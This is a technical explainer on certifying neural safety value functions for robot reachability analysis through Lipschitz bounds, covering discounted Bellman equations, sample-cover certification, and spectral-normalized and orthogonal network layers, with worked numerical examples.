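# Lipschitz-constrained neural value functions for certifiable reachability

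## What is a safety value function, and what does a Lipschitz bound add?

Reachability analysis studies which states a dynamical system can reach or avoid, given its laws of motion and the limits on its controls. Engineers use it to determine whether a robot, aircraft or road vehicle starting from a given state can be steered so that it never fails. A safety value function assigns each state x a number V(x), which is positive if failure can be avoided forever and negative if it cannot.

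Standard solvers compute V on a grid of states, and their memory and running time grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, far too few for a humanoid robot. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V, but this gives up the guarantee. An engineer can evaluate a network at a million states and find the right sign at every one without knowing whether the sign is right at the states in between. A Lipschitz bound caps how steeply the network's output can change, so a test at one state also limits the values the network can take at nearby states.

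### From the margin to the value

A discrete-time system evolves as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the state at step t, u_t is the action, chosen from a limited set, and f is the dynamics. A policy π picks an action in each state. The failure set contains the states that are failures in themselves, such as a robot overlapping a wall. The constraint margin l(x) is a given function that is negative on the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. It is often the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the obstacle.

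The margin takes no account of motion. A car one metre from a wall has a margin of one metre whether it is parked or doing 100 km/h. The safety value corrects this by taking the worst margin over the whole future, under the best possible policy:

V(x) = max over π of min over t ≥ 0 of l(x_t), starting from x_0 = x.

Strictly, these are a supremum and an infimum. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses this form and this sign. Many other papers measure harm instead of margin, so their negative values are the good ones. The states where V equals 0 form the zero level set, the boundary between the two kinds of state.

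Derajić works out a one-dimensional example. A robot at distance p from a wall moves with velocity v, which is negative when it approaches the wall, and can accelerate or brake by at most ū. The margin is l = p. In continuous time, the value is p when v ≥ 0 and p − v²/(2ū) when v < 0, which is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. If the robot approaches at 4 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop. At 5 m from the wall, its margin is 5 and its value is 1. At 3 m, its margin is still 3, but its value is −1 because no admissible action prevents the crash. The value V never exceeds the margin l, since the worst margin over the future includes the current one.

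### The Bellman equation and its discounted form

The worst margin along a trajectory is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the worst margin from the next state onwards. The best action makes the second number as large as possible. Hence

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u V(f(x,u)) }.

This is the undiscounted safety Bellman equation. It replaces an infinite future with a relation between each state and its successors, which a program can work with. But V is not its only solution. Any constant c below the minimum of the margin l also solves it, because min{l(x), c} = c at every state. If l never falls below −5, for example, c = −10 is a solution that marks every state as unsafe. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) plots a similar spurious solution for the reach-avoid problem, in which the system must also reach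 a target.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by discounting, and learned safe sets for simulated systems of up to 18 state dimensions. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the equation becomes

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u V(f(x,u)) }.

If two candidate functions differ by at most d, applying the right-hand side to each gives results that differ by at most γd, because taking a minimum or a maximum cannot enlarge a difference. An update with this property is called a contraction, and repeating it from any starting guess converges to the same function. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *λ-Reachability* that this function approaches the undiscounted V as γ approaches 1.

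At any fixed γ below 1, the discounted solution can have the wrong sign. Suppose a vehicle has no working controls, and its margins over the coming steps are 4, 3, 2, 1 and then −1 permanently. Its true value is −1 at all five states. With γ = 0.9, the discounted solution is −1 at the last state, then −0.8, −0.52 and −0.17 going backwards, and +0.25 at the first. A state four steps from an unavoidable crash is therefore classified as safe, even with no learning error. With γ = 0.99, the same state gets −0.86. The error always overestimates safety, because the update mixes in l(x), which is never smaller than the term it is mixed with. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) notes that some discounted formulations gain contraction by changing the original meaning of reachability.

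An older discounted form, which multiplies only the successor's value by γ, has a different flaw. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) traces this form to work by Akametalu and coauthors. When translated to a signed, bounded margin, it keeps every doomed state negative, but it gives a state that stays safe forever a value of exactly 0, because the discounted future margins shrink towards 0. A proof that relies on positive values therefore can't use those states, which is a good reason to accept the other form's flaw and set γ close to 1.

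Reinforcement learning fits a network to the discounted equation from experience. The program runs the system, stores each transition (state, action, next state) in a replay buffer, and draws from the buffer at random. The network is a critic Q(x,u), an estimate of the safety value after taking action u in state x and acting as safely as possible from then on, so that V(x) = max_u Q(x,u). For each stored transition Tabbara and colleagues compute the target

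y_t = (1 − γ) l(x_t) + γ min{ l(x_t), max_u Q(x_{t+1}, u) }

and adjust the weights to shrink the average of (Q(x_t, u_t) − y_t)². With continuous actions a program cannot try them all, so a second network, the actor, proposes the maximising one. Training often begins with a lower γ and raises it along the way. The discounted baseline that Chen and colleagues train for a humanoid goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

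### The ball argument

Suppose the network is now trained and frozen. Its Lipschitz constant L_V is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so for any two states x and y

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L_V · ‖x − y‖.

Any number larger than the true constant also satisfies the inequality and also serves in what follows, only less efficiently.

The other ingredient is a cover of radius ρ: a finite set of sampled states x_1, …, x_N such that every state in the region of interest lies within ρ of at least one of them. Take a state x in the ball of radius ρ around the sample x_i. The inequality gives

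V(x) ≥ V(x_i) − L_V · ‖x − x_i‖ ≥ V(x_i) − L_V · ρ.

If V(x_i) is greater than L_V · ρ, the right-hand side is positive, so one evaluation of the network is enough to prove that V is positive on the entire ball. If every sample in the cover passes this test, V is positive on the whole region.

In the robot and wall example, distances range from 0 to 10 m and approach speeds from 0 to 4 m/s. If we treat a metre and a metre per second as equal lengths, we can cut this rectangle into squares of side 0.2 and sample the centre of each, which takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 samples. The farthest points of a square from its centre are its corners, so ρ is 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. If the network has L_V = 2.5, the threshold L_V · ρ is about 0.354. A sample with output 1.0 passes, and the output stays above 0.64 throughout its ball. A sample with output 0.3 does not pass, because the lower bound is about −0.05.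 The test leaves that ball undecided, though the output may well be positive everywhere in it. Halving the side of the squares to 0.1 halves the threshold to 0.177, so a sample with output 0.3 passes, but the grid then needs 4,000 samples.

Without the bound, samples don't limit the output between them. If two neighbouring samples 0.2 apart both have output 1.0, a slope of at most 2.5 keeps the output at the midpoint at or above 0.75. With a slope of up to 30, the midpoint output could be −2 even though both samples still have output 1.0.

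The same step appears wherever people certify learned functions. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) states it as a lemma about a different quantity, the amount by which a learned controller violates a stability condition. The step requires only a function with a known Lipschitz constant and a set of samples, so it doesn't depend on how the network was trained or how smooth the true safety value is.

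### A proved sign is weaker than proved safety

The ball argument is general, but it proves only that the network's output is positive, not that the system is safe where the output is positive. These claims are easy to confuse because both involve proving something about where V is positive.

Write S for the set of states where the network's output is positive. To be a safe set, S must contain no failure states, so that l(x) ≥ 0 throughout S. It must also be control-invariant, meaning that from every state in S, some admissible action leads to a next state in S. If both conditions hold, then by induction a suitable choice of actions can keep a system that starts in S there forever, so it never reaches a failure state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) states the requirement for a system with a fixed controller: one must exhibit a set that trajectories never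 leave, that contains the starting states and that excludes the unsafe ones. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) defines a safe set as a control-invariant subset of the states that satisfy the constraints.

A constant network shows that proving the output positive does not prove the states safe. If every weight is zero and the final bias is 1, then V(x) = 1 for all x. The Lipschitz constant is 0, the smallest possible, so the threshold L_V · ρ is 0 for any radius ρ, and a single sample is enough to prove that the output is positive over the entire state space. The proof is correct, but the positive set includes failure states, such as those inside the wall. The set is still control-invariant, because it is the whole state space and no trajectory can leave it.

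A network can also make the opposite mistake by reproducing the margin exactly, so that V(x) = p in the braking example. This V has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its positive set contains no failure states. But the set includes the state 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, from which the robot hits the wall at 2 m/s even under full braking. The set fails to be invariant at states closer to the wall. With a time step of 0.1 s, full braking takes a robot at 0.1 m and 4 m/s to −0.29 m in one step, and every other action takes it further past the wall.

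Derajić removes one of these two problems by design. The network learns a non-negative correction, and V is the margin l minus that correction. V therefore never exceeds l, whatever the weights, so the positive set contains no failure states. It can still contain doomed states, wherever the learned correction is smaller than the true braking distance. Ruling them out requires testing where the system goes next, so the calculation must include the smoothness of the dynamics and the policy as well as L_V. For this reason, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which covers functions that play much the same role as V, begins by estimating Lipschitz constants for both the function and the dynamics.

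### Why a trained critic comes without a proof

Training could supply what the ball argument leaves out if it produced a function W that satisfied the undiscounted Bellman equation exactly at every state. Any state x where W was positive would then be safe, because W could not exceed the margin l, and in each state some action would lead to a next state with at least as high a value. Following those actions from x would keep the margin at or above W(x) forever. This holds even for the equation's spurious solutions, which err by calling safe states doomed.

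Training does not produce an exact solution. The loss is an average over stored transitions, so it can be small even when the error is large at a particular state or at states that never entered the buffer. Li and colleagues report that their training method often settles on a suboptimal solution with a near-zero loss. Small errors matter because only the sign of the value counts, and Derajić points out that even a slight bias in the values can move the zero level set. Discounting adds the optimistic error computed earlier. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains such a critic for a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom and treats its sign as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. Tabbara and colleagues accept an action only when the critic's output is at least some ε > 0. This margin is a sensible allowance for learning errors, but it does not bound them.

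Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, where one drone must overtake another and fly through a gate. They drew starting states from the learned set, meaning the states where the network's output is positive, and ran the learned policy against random disturbances. The policy succeeded from 88.9 percent of these states, and from 99.2 percent in a highway overtaking task. Some of the failures may have come from the policy rather than from errors in the value function, since a better policy might have succeeded from the same state. The researchers also certified a set of states after training by bounding every trajectory that the disturbances allow. The policy succeeded from every starting state they drew from that set in both tasks.

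## Is the true safety value Lipschitz, and with what constant?

The ball argument works for any network with a known Lipschitz constant, however rough the true safety value is. The true value still matters because the network should learn it. If the true value has a slope of 50 near the zero level set, or jumps there, a network with a slope of at most 2.5 can't match it there.

Tabbara and colleagues assume that the margin l is Lipschitz, and a signed distance always has a constant of 1. The value V can have a larger constant because it depends on whole trajectories, and two trajectories that start close together can end far apart. In the robot and wall example, an approaching robot has V = p − v²/(2ū). With ū = 2 m/s², the slope is 1 in position and |v|/2 in velocity. At 4 m/s, the steepest slope is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, which is more than twice the slope of the margin, and it increases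 with speed.

### How fast trajectories separate

In continuous time, the system follows ẋ = f(x,u), where f has Lipschitz constant L in the state. If two copies of the system start at x and y and receive the same controls, Grönwall's inequality bounds the distance between them after time s by e^(Ls)·‖x − y‖. Their margins then differ by at most L_l·e^(Ls)·‖x − y‖, where L_l is the Lipschitz constant of l. Taking the worst margin up to time T and then the best controls cannot enlarge the difference beyond this bound at s = T, so the value over that horizon has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_l·e^(LT).

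For the robot, L is 1 per second and braking from 4 m/s takes 2 s, so the bound is e², or about 7.4, while the true constant is 2.24. The bound is loose because it allows for exponential separation, but two robots with slightly different speeds drift apart only linearly.

The factor e^(LT) grows without limit as the horizon T increases, but discounting can stop this growth. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, by Isabelle El-Hajj and colleagues, analyses a value that multiplies the margin at time s by e^(−λs), where λ is the discount rate. The discounted margins from starts x and y then differ by at most L_l·e^((L−λ)s)·‖x − y‖ at time s. If λ is at least L, this bound is largest at s = 0, so the constant is L_l for every horizon, including an infinite one. If λ is smaller than L, the constant over horizon T is bounded by L_l·e^((L−λ)T),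 which grows without limit as T increases.

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that, for any positive λ, the infinite-horizon value stays continuous even then, because discounting makes the distant future negligible and the value over the remaining finite horizon is Lipschitz. But a continuous function can be infinitely steep at a point, as the square root is at 0, and then it has no Lipschitz constant.

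### A value that jumps

Without any discount, even continuity can fail. Li and colleagues give an example with a single state variable, which moves according to

x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d).

The controller chooses u between −1 and 1, and a disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5 opposes it. The reach-avoid task is to bring x below −1 without letting it fall to −2. The margin r(x) = −(x + 1) is positive in the target, and the margin c(x) = x + 2 is positive while the system respects the constraint. Li and colleagues clip both margins to [−10, 10]. For a given stopping time, a trajectory's score is the smaller of r at that time and the lowest c up to then. Its undiscounted value is the highest such score over all stopping times.

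The controller's strongest push towards the target is u = −1 and the worst disturbance is d = 0.5, which together give x⁺ = 1.01x − 0.005. Under this map, a state at x = 0.5 never moves, and any other state's distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. A state that starts at 0.49 therefore enters the target after about 500 steps. Just below 0.5 the value is about 0.5, the score for stopping near x = −1.5, where the two margins are equal. At 0.5 the value is r(0.5) = −1.5, so it drops by 2 at that point, although both margins have a slope of 1.

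### Discounting every margin

Li and colleagues remove the jump by multiplying each margin by γ^t, where t is the step at which it occurs. A trajectory that stops at step t scores

min{ γ^t·r(x_t), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ·c(x_τ) },

and V_γ is the best score the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. It is the only bounded solution of

V_γ(x) = max_u min_d min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γ·V_γ(f(x,u,d)) } }.

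If r, c and f have Lipschitz constants L_r, L_c and L_f in the state, and γL_f is below 1, then V_γ is Lipschitz with constant at most max(L_r, L_c). Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that the value is Lipschitz under this condition. The proof is a discrete-time version of the continuous-time argument. After t steps, two trajectories with the same inputs are at most L_f^t times as far apart as they were at the start, and the discount multiplies the difference in their margins by γ^t. Since (γL_f)^t never exceeds 1, the bound on the discounted difference is largest at t = 0.

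In the one-dimensional example L_f is 1.01, so γ must be below about 0.9901. This limit is sharp. A trajectory starting a distance δ below 0.5 takes about ln(2/δ)/ln(1.01) steps to reach −1.5, and discounting over that many steps makes the value roughly proportional to δ^a, with a = ln(1/γ)/ln(1.01). At γ = 0.99 the exponent is just above 1 and the slope stays finite. At γ = 0.995 the exponent is about one half, so the value grows roughly as √δ, and the average slope between 0.5 and the starting point rises from about 3.5 at δ = 0.01 to about 34 at δ = 0.0001.

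*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2026) proves the continuous-time counterpart, that the value is Lipschitz if the discount rate λ exceeds L. This implies the discrete-time condition γL_f < 1, because over a time step Δt the discount factor is γ = e^(−λΔt) and L_f is at most e^(LΔt). A discount factor can therefore be interpreted only with its time step, since γ = 0.95 is a rate of about 0.5 per second with steps of 0.1 s but about 2.6 per second with steps of 0.02 s.

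Neither condition is necessary. With steps of 0.1 s, the robot in front of the wall has L_f ≈ 1.051, so γL_f < 1 only if γ is below about 0.951. But the distance between two such robots grows only linearly, so any γ below 1 eventually makes the discounted distance shrink. At γ = 0.99, the discounted distance peaks after about 100 steps at 3.7 times the initial distance, so the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most 3.7 times that of the margins.

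L causes a practical difficulty because it is a worst case over the whole region. If a collision model or a fast rotor gives L = 10 per second anywhere, the guarantee requires a discount rate of at least 10 per second. A margin half a second ahead then has a weight of e^(−5), less than 1 percent.

### The standard discount

Reinforcement learning papers usually discount differently, with the equation that Fisac and colleagues introduced:

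V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u V(f(x,u)) }.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this discount as the way to make the infinite-horizon problem learnable. The solution's Lipschitz constant follows from the equation.

Suppose some function W has constant K, and apply the right-hand side to it. One step of the dynamics stretches distances by at most L_f, so max_u W(f(x,u)) has a constant of at most L_f·K. The minimum of two functions has a constant no larger than the larger of theirs. The result therefore has a constant of at most

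(1 − γ) L_l + γ max{ L_l, L_f·K }.

Start the iteration from W = l, so that K = L_l. If L_f is at least 1, the second entry in the maximum is never the smaller one, and each round replaces K by (1 − γ)L_l + γL_f·K. When γL_f is below 1, these numbers rise towards a limit, which bounds the constant of the solution:

L_l (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f).

If L_f is below 1, the constant simply stays at L_l.

With L_f = 1.02, the bound is about 1.2 L_l at γ = 0.9, 1.6 L_l at γ = 0.95, 2.8 L_l at γ = 0.97 and 50 L_l at γ = 0.98. There is no finite bound once γ reaches 1/1.02 ≈ 0.9804. The formula is the average of L_l·L_f^k when the number of steps k is random and the episode continues with probability γ after each step, which fits Chen and colleagues' interpretation of γ. For V_γ, the corresponding constant is the largest of the terms L_l·(γL_f)^k instead of an average, so it stays at L_l for all γ up to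 1/1.02.

Mixing in l also keeps the solution at or above the undiscounted V, as in the earlier example of the vehicle without working controls. Starting from V, one update gives (1 − γ)l + γV, which is at least V, and further updates never lower it. The positive set therefore contains every state with positive V, but it can also contain unsafe states.

An uncontrolled system shows how many unsafe states the discounted value can label safe. Let x⁺ = 1.02x and l(x) = 1 − |x|, cut off at −10. Only x = 0 is safe, since the system drifts outwards from every other start until it fails. The undiscounted value is 1 at x = 0 and −10 everywhere else. With γ = 0.95, the discounted value near 0 is 1 − 1.61|x|, so its slope reaches the bound, and it is positive for all |x| below about 0.62. From x = 0.6, the system fails on the 26th step, but the discounted value is +0.04. Raising γ shrinks this false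 safe set and makes the discounted value steeper.

The exact solution of the safety equation gives a set that is too large, although Li and colleagues (2022) describe the set that Fisac and colleagues learn as conservative, meaning too small. Their description fits the reach-avoid version of this discount, which mixes in the score for stopping immediately. That score is never above the true value, so the error is on the cautious side.

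### The minimum discounted reward

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had earlier asked which quantity to discount. Multiplying l itself by e^(−λt) has an odd effect on positive margins. It makes a distant margin smaller, so the minimum is more likely to select it, although discounting is meant to give the future less influence. They therefore cut l off at ±M and discount l − M, which is never positive:

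Z(x) = M + the minimum over t of e^(−λt)·(l(x_t) − M), under the best control.

The corresponding update is a contraction. When started from zero instead of the usual initial guess, it converged to the same function to within 0.0003. The shift by M does not change the differences between trajectories, so by the earlier argument Z has Lipschitz constant L_l whenever λ is at least L.

Z is also at or above V, and no single level of Z marks the exact boundary. But if every trajectory reaches its worst margin within a time τ̄, every state with Z above M(1 − e^(−λτ̄)) is safe. Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a system with the robot's dynamics that had to keep its position between 0 and 4 and its speed at or below 3. With τ̄ = 2, the threshold is 18 percent of M at λ = 0.1 and 33 percent at λ = 0.2, and the smaller rate gave the tighter set. But both rates are well below this system's L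 of 1 per second. At λ = 1, where the constant L_l is guaranteed, the threshold would be 86 percent of M, and few safe states would have Z above it.

The drifting system x⁺ = 1.02x makes the formulations easy to compare. All discounted rows use γ = 0.95 per step.

| Function | x = 0 (safe) | x = 0.1 (fails at step 117) | x = 0.6 (fails at step 26) | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin l | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
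| Undiscounted value | 1 | −10 | −10 | none |
| Fisac and colleagues | 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.61 |
| Akametalu and colleagues | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Every margin discounted, as in Li and colleagues | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | at most 1 |

The minimum discounted reward equals the margin here because the discount outpaces the drift, so the discounted reward is always lowest at the present moment. This minimum is therefore as smooth as the margin and contains no information about the dynamics. Of the three discounted functions, only the one in the last row is negative at both doomed states, and its values there are tiny.

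### The exact set at every discount

The signs in the last row are correct because γ^t is positive, so multiplying a margin by it doesn't change the margin's sign. A trajectory therefore has a positive discounted score exactly when its undiscounted score is positive. Li and colleagues conclude that the set where V_γ is positive equals the true reach-avoid set for every γ between 0 and 1, so training can keep γ fixed instead of raising it towards 1. Li, Gong and Herbert prove the same in continuous time for every positive discount rate. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recovers the exact set of states that can reach a target, but its value sums a running cost along the trajectory instead of taking a minimum.

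For pure safety problems, with no target to reach, discounting every margin has the same flaw as the older discounted form described earlier. States that can stay safe forever get a value of exactly 0, so the ball argument has no slack. Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that these states get a value of 0 when r is −1 everywhere. The learned version was also unreliable. In a simulation of three moving carts with six state variables, they drew 1,000 starting positions from the learned safe set, and the system stayed within the constraints for 600 steps from 79.2 percent of them.

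One way to get positive values back is to turn the safety problem into a reach-avoid problem. The designer picks a target in which the system can certainly stay forever, such as the robot at rest away from the wall, and finds the states from which the system can get there without failing. The system must be able to stay in the target because a reach-avoid value guarantees nothing after it arrives. To control what happens after that, Li, Gong and Herbert add a second function that steers the system into an invariant part of the target and keeps it there.

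### What a small γ costs

A discounted reach-avoid value is positive on the whole reach-avoid set, but it shrinks as the time needed to reach the target grows. A state that first reaches the target at step t has a value of at most γ^t times the largest possible r. In the one-dimensional example, a start at x = 0 takes 111 steps to reach the target. Its undiscounted value is about 0.5, but its value is about 0.12 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.0004 with γ = 0.95. The controller can never reach the target from a start at 0.5 or above. These starts have a value of exactly 0, because the best the controller can do is postpone a negative score indefinitely. With γ = 0.95, a learning error of 0.001 is enough to hide the difference between them and x = 0.

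The same shrinkage limits the ball argument, which requires an output above L_V·ρ. That threshold was 0.354 in the first robot grid. If r is never above 1 and the network reproduces V_γ perfectly, states that need more than 20 steps can't pass at γ = 0.95, and states that need more than 103 can't pass at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues' certificates avoid this problem because they check the margins along a trajectory rather than the size of the learned value.

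Small values cause problems even without a neural network. In 2022, Li and colleagues computed a two-dimensional reach-avoid set on a grid with several discount factors. The sets should in theory have been identical but differed somewhat, and the researchers suspect that powers of a small γ become hard to distinguish from zero. They also tried a training penalty that lowers the learned value. In the three-cart simulation, a penalty weight of 0.05 reduced the learned set to 82.5 percent of its original size and raised the success rate from 85.4 to 91.3 percent. The runs had different numbers of training epochs, so the penalty may not explain the entire change.

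In 2024, Li and colleagues ran experiments with different values of γ. The critic loss, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the Bellman equation, fell quickly when γ was small enough to make the value Lipschitz. They estimated the volume of the learned set from 10,000 random states and found that a small γ can make the set too small, because states that reach the target late have values near zero and numerical errors can turn these negative. A large γ can bring back discontinuities, which destabilised training and led to suboptimal solutions.

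The third quantity, the average time to reach the target, grew with γ. This matches a theorem in the same paper. If a fast and a slow policy have equal scores at some γ, the slow one scores strictly lower at a sufficiently smaller γ. A small γ therefore favours policies that finish early, which may be useful in a drone race.

The drone race and the highway task both use γ = 0.95, which keeps the value Lipschitz without making the learned set needlessly small. Both tasks are short, with certificate horizons of 15 steps in the race and 30 on the highway, so γ^t falls only to 0.46 and 0.21. In a 200-step task, the same γ would multiply the final margin by about 0.00004.

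## How is a network built so that its Lipschitz constant is known?

A designer can determine how steep the network has to be from the slope of the true value. The ball argument also requires a proven upper bound on the network's slope, which ordinary training does not provide. A trained ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but Wang and Manchester (2023) point out in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with two layers. Designers therefore usually choose the bound first and restrict the weights so that training can't violate it.

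### The composition rule

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. In general,

Lip(f_K ∘ … ∘ f_1) ≤ Lip(f_1) · Lip(f_2) · … · Lip(f_K),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f and f_1 acts first.

A linear layer computes Wx + b. Its outputs for two inputs x and y differ by W(x − y), so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖. The usual activation functions act on each coordinate separately and have slopes between 0 and 1. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. The attention layers used in transformers are an exception. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras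 et al., 2026) explains that attention has no upper limit on its slope because it weights its input by scores that depend on that input.

When a network adds two functions, the result has a constant of at most the sum of their constants. Derajić's V is the margin l, with constant 1, minus a learned correction. If the correction has constant K, V has a constant of at most 1 + K. In the robot and wall example, the correction is the braking distance v²/(2ū), whose slope reaches 2 at 4 m/s. The rule therefore gives a bound of 3, while the true constant is 2.24. Both rules assume that all the parts stretch the same direction as much as they can, so their bounds always hold but are often larger than necessary.

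### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

The easiest way to make a network smoother is to add a penalty to the training loss. A gradient penalty increases the loss when the network's slope at sampled inputs differs from a target. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, object that it acts only around those samples and requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network. For a safety value function, the samples come from the replay buffer. If the robot rarely visited the states just short of failure, the penalty has little effect on the slope there, where the sign of the value function is hardest to get right.

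A penalty on the weights covers all inputs at once. Parseval networks add the term (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss for each weight matrix W, where the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. The term is zero only if W is orthogonal, in which case its spectral norm is 1. But training balances this term against the rest of the loss, and *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) warns that the weights can end up far from orthogonal when the loss gradients are large, particularly if training stops early. Small excesses also multiply across layers, so six layers with a spectral norm of 1.05 each give a Lipschitz bound of 1.34.

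An engineer can still certify a network trained this way by computing the spectral norms of the final weights and multiplying them. The product is a valid bound, but it can't be chosen before training, and it may be so large that checking a fine enough cover would take too much computation.

### Spectral normalization

Miyato and colleagues divide each weight matrix by its own spectral norm before using it:

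W̄ = W / ‖W‖.

The optimiser adjusts W freely, but the layer applies only W̄, whose spectral norm is 1. The method was introduced to stabilise the training of image generators, where it limits the Lipschitz constant of the network that classifies images as real or generated.

Computing ‖W‖ exactly at every training step would be slow, so the program estimates it by power iteration. It keeps a vector u of length 1 and repeats two operations:

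v ← Wu / ‖Wu‖, then u ← Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖.

Multiplying by W and Wᵀ amplifies the component of u along the most stretched direction more than the others, so u turns towards that direction and vᵀWu approaches ‖W‖. For example, if W stretches the first axis by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and u starts at (0.6, 0.8), the estimates of ‖W‖ after one, two and three rounds are 2.771, 2.997 and 3.000.

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, run one round per training step. This works because the weights change slowly, so the vector u carried over from the previous step is already close to its converged value. After training, they run 100 rounds once for each layer. A proof needs these extra rounds because the estimates approach ‖W‖ from below, and dividing by an estimate that is too low leaves the layer's constant above 1. In the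 example, dividing by 2.771 would leave a constant of 1.083. The program then stores W̄, so the finished network runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

The division shrinks every singular value by the same factor, so the matrix in the example then stretches the first axis by 1 and the second by 1/3. Five such layers in a row would shrink a difference along the second axis by a factor of 243. Miyato and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method does not constrain the proportions between singular values, since a layer can then use many features or few. This is a drawback for a value function that needs a slope near its cap in several directions, because the network's real slope can easily fall far below the bound.

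### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so all its singular values equal 1. A layer with weight matrix W rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance, and backpropagation through the layer preserves the length of gradients. Designers compute W from an unconstrained matrix using a fixed formula, and the optimiser adjusts the unconstrained matrix.

The Björck iteration starts from a free matrix A_0 with a spectral norm of at most 1 and repeats

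A_{k+1} = A_k (I + ½(I − A_kᵀA_k)).

Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the sequence is 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. For s between 0 and 1 the result never exceeds 1, so the layer is still 1-Lipschitz if the program stops early, even though the matrix is not quite orthogonal. According to the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024), three steps are often enough in training, while the finished network gets more, for example 15. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on the Parseval penalty alone, with the right step size, is this same iteration. The penalty method gives no guarantee because it mixes these steps with steps on the task loss, whereas an orthogonal layer applies them after the optimiser's update.

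The Cayley transform needs no iteration. It first builds a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose transpose is its negative, from a free square matrix M, and then converts it:

A = M − Mᵀ, Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If A has 0.5 in the top right corner, −0.5 in the bottom left and zeros on the diagonal, Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) applied the formula to image networks. The formula requires a matrix inverse for every layer at every training step.

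The matrix exponential also turns a skew-symmetric A into an orthogonal matrix:

Q = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The same A now gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. A program can only sum a finite number of the series' terms. For the convolutional layers of image networks, the program has to recompute the series on every input, even after training. The value networks here take a short list of numbers and use ordinary matrices, so the program can compute Q once after training and store it.

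Brau and colleagues list further formulas, such as M(MᵀM)^(−1/2), which gives the orthogonal matrix closest to M. They also describe methods that enforce the constraint in the optimiser. The weights start orthogonal, and at each step the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would lead away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then moves along that set. These methods need no formula inside the layer, but they need a special update rule for training.

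An orthogonal layer is more constrained than a proof requires. A square one can't shrink any input, so a later layer has to discard irrelevant state variables. An orthogonal matrix of size 512 has 130,816 degrees of freedom, about half of the 262,144 in an unrestricted matrix. The Cayley transform narrows the choice further because it reaches only matrices with determinant +1, as *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes. These include rotations but no single reflection, and the exponential has the same restriction. Orthogonal weights also don't help if the activation reduces the slope, as ReLU does whenever it outputs 0, so designers often pair them with activations that only reorder their inputs.

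### Layers from a single matrix condition

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found a condition that covers many of these constructions. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. Then the linear layer

g(x) = W T^(−1/2) x + b

is 1-Lipschitz. The proof takes one line: the squared length of WT^(−1/2)z is zᵀT^(−1/2)(WᵀW)T^(−1/2)z, which is at most zᵀz because WᵀW is at most T.

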